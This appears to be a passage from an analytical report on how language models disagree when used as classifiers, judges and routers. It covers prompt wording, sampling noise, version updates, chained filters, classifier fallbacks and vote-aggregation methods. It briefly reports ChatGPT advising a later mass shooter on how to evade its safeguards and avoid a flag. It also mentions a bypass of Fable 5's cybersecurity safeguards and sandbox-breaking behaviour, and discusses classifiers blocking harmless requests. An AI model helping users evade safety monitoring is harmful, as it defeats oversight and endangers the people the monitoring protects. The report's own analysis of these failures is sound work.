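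The citations are weaker evidence of what caused the disagreement than they seem. A model that labels a post "porn" will naturally quote the rule on porn, whatever led it to that label, so some of the difference in citations follows from the difference in labels. But the models' decisions were not just noise, since 95% to 96% of a model's labels stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy it saw.

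### Wording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's decision even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models as safety judges and reworded the policy without changing its meaning. With the original wording, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the items. The rewordings changed some of each model's verdicts, but mostly on different items. For every pair, both models changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one did. An engineer who adjusts a prompt until one model gives stable answers has therefore learned little about how another model will respond to it.

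Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared the effect of wording with the effect of changing the model. Three judge models rated the safety of 141 answers, with several wordings of the prompt and repeated runs. Messing then divided the uncertainty in the average safety score among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
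|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| The answers themselves differ | 20.8% |
| Judges differ on particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges respond differently to a wording | 12.4% |
| Wording, on average over the judges | under 0.5% |
| Random variation between runs | under 0.5% |

Three of these sources, which add up to 73%, involve the choice of judge. Wording had almost no effect on average because the same change could make one judge stricter and another more lenient.

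These shares describe an average over many answers, where random variation mostly cancels out. Messing reports that the variation was large for individual answers. A routing system decides one case at a time, so the variation doesn't cancel out for the person whose case it is.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared numerical ratings from the models of seven providers and also found large differences between models. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts. The share fell to 13% when the models rated integrity. A cut-off chosen for one model's scores could therefore send very different cases to review when applied to another model's scores.

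Changing the language of a case might also change a model's decision. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found similar levels of agreement between models across languages, but two models can agree equally often in English and Spanish even if both change many of their verdicts.

### Random sampling

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable word.

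Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation in a model's answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, explains that the remaining changes occur on the few items where two answers are almost equally likely. In a routing system, these items would be the borderline cases. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0.

How much verdicts vary depends heavily on the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini repeatedly judged which of two answers was better for each of 12 questions. Its rate of flipped verdicts was 0% on three questions and 46% on another. The rate was at most 4% on each of the three general-knowledge questions and at least 28% on each of the three programming questions.

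Average scores can hide this instability. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five models at temperature 0 and found that the standard deviation of their performance scores over five runs never exceeded 0.008. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) report that Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs of a task on political advertising, but warn that a stable score can hide changes in where a model makes its mistakes. For example, if a model flags one urgent message only in the first run and another only in the second, the number of misses stays the same.

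Chance can also affect a router's training. Routers often learn from records of whether a small model could answer a question or needed help from a larger one. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* found that rewording the question or running the small model again could change this record. Routers made better choices when trained on records that combined several runs and wordings.

To separate a model's own noise from a real difference between two models, an engineer has to run each model more than once. Suppose model A flags a case in 70% of its runs and model B flags it in 60%. If each model runs once, they disagree with probability

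0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%.

The difference between models A and B accounts for only one percentage point of their disagreement. The rest also occurs between runs of the same model. Two runs of A disagree 42% of the time and two runs of B 48%, an average of 45%.

In general, if the models flag the case with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B and the runs are independent, the disagreement beyond their average noise is

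(*p*_A − *p*_B)².

In the example, this is 0.1² = 0.01. If A flagged the case in every run and B in none, the value would be 1, and all of the disagreement would come from the models.

### Model updates

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still get cases wrong that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips. They studied updates of small, open models, all of which had raised average accuracy. In five updates tested on one set of programming problems, each old version had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new version failed on 17 to 40 of those.

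In that study, each version answered only once, at temperature 0. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used repeated runs to separate the effect of an update from noise. Four small models answered 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the share of right answers moved by more than variation between runs could explain.

By this standard, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed the results on 21% of the questions but raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 changed 28% and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Qwen improved on 15.3% of the questions and got worse on 12.7%. A further check, which shuffled the version labels, could not rule out chance as the explanation for the number of declines.

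Comparing a single answer from each version did not detect these changes reliably. In the Llama update, this method marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) were noise. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had really changed.

The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama got worse at physics but improved in law, economics and psychology. Qwen got worse at law but improved in physics, economics and psychology. An organisation whose cases all come from one field could therefore lose accuracy by installing a version that is better overall. The tests used small models and exam questions, so the percentages may not apply to today's leading models on routing tasks.

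Updates also change how strict a model is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured how much the top-scoring 30% of items changed between old and new versions of models that score items. The change between versions exceeded the average change between two runs of the same version by 11.9 percentage points for Qwen, 13.8 for Mistral and 34.8 for Gemma. Much of the total change for Mistral was noise, since two runs of the old version had a rank correlation of only 0.34.

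It is hard to predict whether a new model will be stricter or more lenient. In the same study, DeepSeek's more capable v4-pro was more lenient than v4-flash, while a change between two GPT models increased strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essay grading, and all five shifted how severely the models graded. The models ran on a provider's servers, so changes in the provider's software may have contributed. If the cut-off stays the same after such a shift, a different share of cases goes to review.

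An organisation could keep using the old model for the cases that an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. The approach also introduces errors when it sends back cases that only the new model gets right. Of the three examples they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

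Users do not always know that a model has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots for the same judgements every day. In late September, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface that did not state which model it used. The most visible sign of the change was a renamed option, but the chatbot's average score for presidential actions then fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its average confidence from 4.05 to 2.92.

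Companies that connect to a model through software can run into the same problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that OpenAI model names containing "latest" switch to new versions without notice. They advise researchers to record the exact version, prompt, settings and date of access. Without that record, an organisation whose escalations rise cannot tell whether its cases or its model changed.

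## What does divergence do to an escalation system?

Many escalation systems work in stages. An inexpensive filter reads every case and passes on the ones it flags, a second model checks those, and a human reviewer reads whatever remains. Each stage can drop a case, and equally accurate models can drop different ones, so replacing one model with another can change how many cases reach the reviewer and which people get help.

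### How misses add up

Suppose a filter catches 90% of urgent cases, and a second model flags 90% of the urgent cases it receives. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the urgent cases that arrive, the whole chain catches about 73%. The cases the filter misses never reach the later stages, so the chain would catch only 90% even if the second model and the reviewer were perfect.

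If an engineer tested both models on the full set of urgent cases, multiplying their catch rates gives the chain's catch rate only if their errors are independent. In that case, two models that each catch 90% of urgent cases catch 81% as a chain. If both models miss the same cases, the chain catches 90%, and if they never miss the same case, it catches 80%. Disagreement about urgent cases lowers the chain's catch rate because every stage has to escalate a case for the chain to catch it.

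In exchange, a chain produces fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages a day, model A catches 190 of the 200 urgent messages and model B catches 160. If A reads everything and B checks the messages A flags, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 152 urgent messages, fewer than either model alone. But false alarms fall to about 20, compared with 980 for A and 196 for B. Reversing the order gives the same result but changes how many messages the second model has to check. A would pass 1,170 messages to B, while B would pass 356 to A.

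Reviewers label only the cases they see, so their records do not include the filter's misses. To find misses, someone has to read a random sample of the cases the filter did not flag. Model B leaves 9,644 messages unflagged, 40 of them urgent. A reviewer who read 500 of the unflagged messages would find about two urgent ones, too few for a reliable estimate of the miss rate.

### Replacing one model in the chain

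Suppose the service replaces its filter with a new one that has the same accuracy:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Misses | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 90 | 40 |
| Messages sent to reviewers | 280 | 180 |
| Share of these that are urgent | 68% | 78% |

The reviewers would probably welcome the change. They receive 36% fewer messages and a larger share of them are urgent, but they don't see the 50 extra misses.

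Reviewers have limited time, so a filter that misses fewer urgent messages is not always better for the service as a whole. If reviewers can read 500 messages a day and take them in random order, they read all of model B's flags, including 160 urgent messages, but only 43% of model A's, including about 81 urgent ones. Model A's higher catch rate would be useful only if the model also ranked its flags by risk.

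A better classifier can reduce the number of cases sent for review without catching fewer violations. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports on a tool that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse. In OpenAI's early tests, the tool cut the number of images needing review by 48% and found roughly the same number of abusive images as the existing system. But the two systems may not have found the same images, and the new one would miss any that only the old one caught.

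### Claude Fable 5 and its fallbacks

Anthropic put a filter of this kind in front of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers check every request. When one of them flags a request about biology, the software sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is a routing decision but not an escalation, because the case goes to a weaker model. If the classifiers miss a dangerous request, an attacker could get the stronger model's help with a biological weapon, while a false alarm gives a student or a doctor a weaker answer.

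Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms or lab results, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

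Engineers could get the same 85% drop in flags by raising the classifier's cut-off, but that would also let more dangerous requests through, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier has improved. Anthropic aimed for a classifier that separates harmless from dangerous requests more precisely. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but didn't report how often it misses them. The 85% drop is therefore good evidence that fewer users lose access to the stronger model, but weaker evidence about safety.

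An earlier replacement had increased false alarms. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin.

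The boundary between blocked and allowed requests has kept moving. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. A programmer who sent the same harmless request three times could have had an answer from Fable in early June, from the weaker Opus 4.8 in July, and from Fable again in November.

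### When divergence is harmless

Two models can route a case differently without affecting the user if both routes lead to the same outcome. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* contains an example. A virology request sent to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5 can fall back to Opus 5. The same request sent directly to Opus 5 stays there, because Opus 5 has no biology fallback. The user gets an answer from Opus 5 in all three cases.

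*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says Anthropic expects Opus to answer most legitimate blocked requests helpfully, so the user may lose little when the model changes. But the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false alarm about biology can affect later answers on other subjects. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything risky.

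Ganesh and colleagues argue that differences between equally good models matter only when choosing another model would change real outcomes. By that standard, most of the disagreement between models A and B is minor. They disagree on about 1,180 of the 10,000 messages. If reviewers judge every flagged message correctly, the choice of model changes who gets help in only 46 cases: 38 urgent messages that only A flags and 8 that only B flags. In the remaining disagreements, a reviewer would read the flagged message and dismiss it. This takes time, and it becomes harmful if the queue delays an urgent message.

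### Police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge case

The last stage of a chain may be a person who applies a written threshold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a chain for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Classifiers and other automated tools look for warning signs. Trained reviewers then examine each flagged conversation in context, along with the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case for a more thorough investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

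In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

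On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother and younger brother, five students and an educational assistant, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The filter had caught the case and passed it to people. They, rather than two models, disagreed about whether it met the threshold. The case shows how much can depend on where an organisation sets its threshold. In a letter to the Canadian government after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the same account.

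That statement came from a company under heavy criticism, after the outcome was known. O'Leary also dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have adopted them before the shooting. A lower threshold does not affect cases that reviewers have already closed unless someone reopens them, and the letter does not mention reopening any.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Mother Jones reports that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar.

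The automated part of the system did later miss Van Rootselaar's second account. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it found hers only after her name became public. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes chat logs in which ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards and avoid a flag. A filter's miss rate among ordinary users may be a poor guide to its miss rate among people trying to evade it.

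OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, as Fortune (2026) reported. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company for negligence in California. On December 3, a judge ordered the chat logs to be made public with only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

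*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. We cannot tell from this count how many of those people were dangerous, or how many dangerous people the company did not refer. A lower threshold for referral should reduce missed cases, but it also exposes more harmless users to a police inquiry over something they wrote in private. The company plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

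### Arbitrary treatment or the same error everywhere

When models differ, a person's treatment can depend on which one reads the case. Two patients with the same symptoms may get different advice because a clinic switched model suppliers between their messages. This seems unfair, since neither did anything to deserve the difference. But if every clinic used the same model, a patient it misjudged would get the same wrong answer everywhere.

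*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that the second problem is usually more serious, and that an arbitrary decision by a single organisation is not normally a special moral wrong. One employer's model may reject a good applicant for no good reason, but the applicant can try other employers. If many employers use the same model, or models built from the same data, the same arbitrary rejection can shut the applicant out of a whole field.

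Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this concern into a measurement. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. Their measure of homogenization is

H = (observed rate of systemic failure) / (product of the individual failure rates).

The denominator is the systemic failure rate expected if failures were independent. An H of 1 means systemic failures are as common as they would be under independence, and a higher value means failures fall on the same people more often than that.

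Suppose 10,000 people with urgent conditions each contact three services, and each service misses 10% of them:

| | Three independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Total misses | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People missed at least once | 2,710 | 1,000 |
| People missed by all three | 10 | 1,000 |
| H | 1 | 100 |

Fewer people get a wrong answer when services share a model, but those who do get the same wrong answer from every service. If one correct answer is enough to get help, different models leave 10 people without it and a shared model leaves 1,000. Using different models has no such advantage if each person contacts only one service, because 1,000 people then go without help either way. Differences between models therefore protect people who can try several services, but make a case less likely to get through a chain in which it must pass every stage.

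Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make failures more uniform. On three datasets used in fairness research, models trained on the same data failed the same individuals more often, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a small final layer made failures more uniform than retraining the whole model did. The language model in these tests, RoBERTa, is far older and smaller than current ones, so the results may not apply to them.

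Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Having everyone use the most accurate model can therefore make decisions worse overall. The result is most relevant where decisions affect each other, as when companies compete for the same applicants. It is less relevant to emergency services, which do not compete for patients.

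Uniform treatment is also sometimes right. Bommasani and colleagues note that every law firm can justifiably reject would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Likewise, every triage service should flag a heart attack. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Peng and Garg in which a shared model helped some applicants find suitable matches, although it made outcomes more variable for people at high risk.

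A system rarely has only one of the two problems. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models and found real similarity between them, but also some diversity from differences in prompts. The amount of similarity is in dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish when researchers change their assumptions about what independent models would do.

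Some researchers recommend deliberate randomness as a remedy for uniform error. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish it from uncontrolled arbitrariness, because an organisation chooses where and how much to use it. Employers could, for example, interview a random selection of borderline applicants, so that the same people do not lose out every time. Randomness is harder to defend in an emergency service, where a patient may have only one chance to get help. Sending some patients at random to a model that misses more cases would harm them without giving anyone a second chance.

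Creel and Hellman's reason for tolerating arbitrary decisions is also weaker for emergency services and the police, because people usually cannot turn to a competitor. These services have a stronger duty to treat like cases alike, and a reason to decide in advance which way to lean when in doubt, as Singh and Castillo did for prisoners. They could also let people request a second look from a different model. If two models independently miss 10% of urgent cases each, a second look would reduce the misses to 1%, whereas the same model would probably repeat most of its errors. But only people who know that a model turned them away can ask for a second look, and someone who got an ordinary automatic reply may never find out.

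## When does a vote beat a single model?

An organisation could have several models judge every case and combine their verdicts, since one model can catch a case that another missed. But a poorly chosen panel is less accurate than its best member, and even a good panel can go wrong if it counts votes by the wrong rule.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the oldest result on this question, a theorem about choosing between two options, in 1785. It assumes that one option is correct, that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

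If three voters are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

If the voters are worse than chance, the theorem reverses, and a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Models with high overall accuracy can still be worse than chance on urgent messages. Suppose three independent models each catch only 40% of urgent messages and wrongly flag 1% of the others. In the earlier stream of 10,000 messages, 200 of them urgent, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 97.8% to 98.7% by cutting false alarms from 98 to 3. But it would catch 70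 urgent messages, compared with 80 for a single model.

A vote can also do worse than the best single model when the voters differ widely in accuracy. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the strong one. If the two weaker models are equally accurate, the majority beats the 90% model only when each of them is right more than 75% of the time.

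*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in real models. The study combined GPT-4o with three smaller models on three tasks: predicting which of two answers people preferred, answering exam questions, and predicting which mothers would drop out of a health programme. The majority vote was less accurate than the best single model on all three, by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Adding four weaker models made the majority vote worse on every task.

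Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never influence each other can still make the same errors, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. Language models often err on the same cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and each model is right on 95% of them. The other 20% are misleading, and each model is right on only 20% of those. Each model is right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 81.5% of the time, rather than the 89.6% expected if their errors were independent. A very large panel would be right on almost every easy case and wrong on almost every misleading one, so its accuracy would fall back to about 80%.

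### Either, both or a majority

Condorcet's theorem treats all errors as equally bad, but in routing a miss is often much worse than a false alarm. A majority is only one possible rule, and the cost of a miss should decide which rule to use. Models A and B from the message example show how. If their errors are independent, their verdicts divide the 10,000 messages into four groups:

| Who flags the message | Urgent | Not urgent | Non-urgent messages per urgent one |
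|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 152 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Only B | 8 | 176 | 22 |
| Only A | 38 | 960 | 25 |
| Neither | 2 | 8,644 | 4,322 |

Requiring both models to flag a message catches 152 urgent messages with about 20 false alarms, the same result as the chain described earlier. Requiring only one of them to flag it catches 198 with about 1,156 false alarms. Model A alone catches 190 with 980. Compared with Model A alone, accepting a flag from either model catches 8 more urgent messages but takes 184 more reviews, or about 23 for each additional urgent message.

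The last column shows when each group is worth reviewing. Reviewing the messages that only B flags is worthwhile if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. For those that only A flags, the threshold is about 25 times. The both rule is therefore best below 22, B alone between 22 and 25, and the either rule above 25. Model A alone is never best, because a slightly larger share of the messages that only B flags are urgent, so they are worth reviewing whenever those that only A flags are.

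With three models, a majority vote is a middle option between acting on any single flag and requiring all three models to flag a message. A majority vote of three independent models with A's error rates would catch 199 urgent messages and raise about 274 false alarms, which is better than A alone on both counts. Acting on any single flag would catch nearly every urgent message but raise about 2,656 false alarms.

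The same trade-off appears with real data. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) used three set-ups of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings as officials or members of the public. Labelling a speaker as a member of the public only when two set-ups agreed gave the most trustworthy labels, while doing so when either of them did found the most members of the public. A majority vote of the three was better than any one alone, even though all three used the same model.

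### Weighted votes

When models are unequal, an organisation can give the better ones more weight. For a choice between two equally likely options, the best weight for a model that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds,

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the option with the larger total weight wins. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and models that are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time get 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41.

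Ai and colleagues prove that no way of combining the models' votes is more accurate on average than a weighted vote, provided that the models' errors are independent and the weights are correct. If all the models are equally accurate, the weighted vote is an ordinary majority vote. The weighted vote beats the best single model unless that model's weight is at least as large as the combined weight of all the others.

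In a simulation of four models with the accuracies above, the 90% model loses the weighted vote only when the other three all disagree with it, because the weights of those three add up to 2.64. The three are then right slightly more often than the strong model, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. An ordinary majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right only 85% of the time. Weighting makes a large difference in this example, mostly because it keeps the weaker models from lowering accuracy.

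A single accuracy figure is not enough when misses and false alarms occur at different rates. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the more general formula. Let π be the share of cases that are urgent, α the share of urgent cases that a model flags, and β the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. The log-odds that a case is urgent are

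ln(π / (1 − π)) + the sum of the models' contributions,

where a model contributes ln(α / (1 − β)) if it flags the case and ln((1 − α) / β) if it does not.

The calculation is easier to follow with ordinary odds, which we multiply instead of adding. Before any model reads a message, the odds of urgency are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag from B multiplies them by 0.80/0.02 = 40, and the lack of a flag from A multiplies them by 0.05/0.90 = 1/18, giving odds of about 1 to 22, the same as in the table. The service should flag the message if these odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

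### Estimating error rates without known answers

These weights require each model's error rates, which an organisation may be unable to calculate because it has no correct labels. It can sometimes estimate them from how often the models agree. Suppose three models make yes-or-no decisions with independent errors, and each model is as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. If their accuracies are *x*, *y* and *z*, the first two agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1).

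Suppose the first model agrees with the second on 74% of cases and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If *x* is the first model's accuracy, then (2*x* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first model is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

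Ai and colleagues call such agreement rates second-order information. One of their methods finds the model accuracies that best explain the observed agreement and uses them to weight the votes. With the four stronger models, using this method instead of a plain majority raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on preferences, from 89.3% to 90.4% on exam questions, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on the health programme. The weighted vote beat the best single model on two of the three tasks, though an organisation without labels would not know which model was best. The gain was larger on exam questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, but the weighted vote was still right only 25% of the time on these, compared with 17% for the majority.

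The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates separate rates for each kind of error. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the correct label of every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how common each label is and how often each model makes each kind of error.
3. Use these rates in the weighted-vote formula to calculate a new probability for every case.
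4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose models C, D and E read 1,000 messages and the majority flags 100. C flagged 90 of those 100 and 1% of the other 900, D flagged 80 and 5%, and E flagged 60 and 10%. Step 3 gives a message that only C flagged a 48% chance of being urgent, and one that only D and E flagged a 52% chance. The second round counts these messages as partly urgent, which lowers the estimates of how many urgent messages D and E catch. The first message's chance then rises to 65%, and the second's falls to 46%. After two rounds, the method therefore follows C's answer when D and E both disagree with it, although it started from a majority vote.

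The calculation would fit the votes equally well with every label reversed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves this by choosing the version that agrees better with the majority, which would be the wrong version for a panel that is usually wrong. The method also assumes that models make errors independently, so two models that share mistakes look more reliable than they are.

A small set of labelled cases can provide a check. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) favours using such a set to calibrate every judge over using it to select a smaller panel. For routing, the set would need enough urgent cases. In the message example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 urgent ones.

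### Voters that share errors

A weighted vote can give too high a probability when its models share errors. In an extreme case, a service runs two identical copies of model B and treats them as independent. When both flag a message, the formula multiplies the odds by 40 twice and gives a 97% chance of urgency. The second copy adds no information, so the real chance is 45%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues correct for this with an Ising model, a tool from physics. It adds a number for each pair of judges, which is positive if the two vote yes together more often than their individual rates would explain, and negative if they do so less often. In the simpler version, these numbers are the same whatever the correct label, and the result is still a weighted vote with adjusted weights. In the fuller version, they depend on the correct label, so which judges vote together is also evidence about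 the label.

In one of their examples, the first of three judges votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that assumes the judges err independently gives a 97% chance that yes is correct, even with the right error rates for every judge. The true chance is 4%, because the first and third judges almost never split this way when yes is correct. The example is contrived, since those two judges vote yes far more often when the correct answer is no than when it is yes. It shows that ignoring dependence can reverse a verdict, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

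They also prove that adding judges does not always solve the problem. In their example, every judge is better than chance. Nearly all the judges vote the same way on positive cases, usually correctly but sometimes not, while their votes are more mixed on negative cases. A rule that assumes the judges err independently treats a lopsided vote as overwhelming evidence for the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The best rule instead treats a lopsided vote in either direction as a sign that the case is positive.

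The researchers tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks:

| Accuracy | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising, simpler version | Ising, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

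Accounting for dependence between judges helped much more than weighting alone. It needed no labelled cases, but it learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled cases per task, and the toxicity and summary tests had many cases with each label. For each label, the fuller version estimates how much each of the 15 pairs of judges tends to vote together. If only 2% of messages are urgent, 3,000 messages contain about 60 urgent ones, which is probably too few for those estimates.

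*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models on whether one sentence follows from another. The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel in every condition. Established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues' main comparison does not include the best single judge, so their gains over a majority vote don't show that their panel would have beaten that judge.

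### The 2024 panel of small judges

Much of the interest in panels comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared GPT-4, then the usual choice for grading other models' answers, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much. On three sets of factual questions, it also agreed better with human graders:

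| Kappa with human graders | GPT-4 | Best small judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the quality of its members, since the best small judge beat GPT-4 on every dataset. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than that judge's, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better than the panel. But Haiku was not the best small judge on TriviaQA, so an advantage of the panel was that users didn't need to know which judge to pick.

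GPT-4 could also have done better with a different prompt. The task was to check whether an answer matched a reference, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4 brought in too much outside knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

The panel's advantage was clearer in how fairly it treated the models it graded. Individual judges tended to favour their own answers, and the panel's scores deviated from human scores more evenly across models than any single judge's did. All these models are now old, so the study better supports testing a panel against its best member than using any particular panel.

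Averaging scores also lets one faulty score distort the result. *RoPoLL* (2026) describes judges whose badly formatted output makes the software record a score of zero. If two judges give a case 4 out of 5 for urgency and a third fails in this way, the average drops to 2.7 and the case may fall below the cut-off. *RoPoLL* replaces the ordinary average with one that resists such outliers.

### Ties and more than two categories

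A panel with an even number of members can tie. In Ai and colleagues' simulation with four unequal models, the votes split two against two on about 21% of yes-or-no questions. Breaking ties at random wastes information. In another of their examples, two models are always right and two guess. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time, but a method that uses agreement rates is always right, because the two perfect models always agree.

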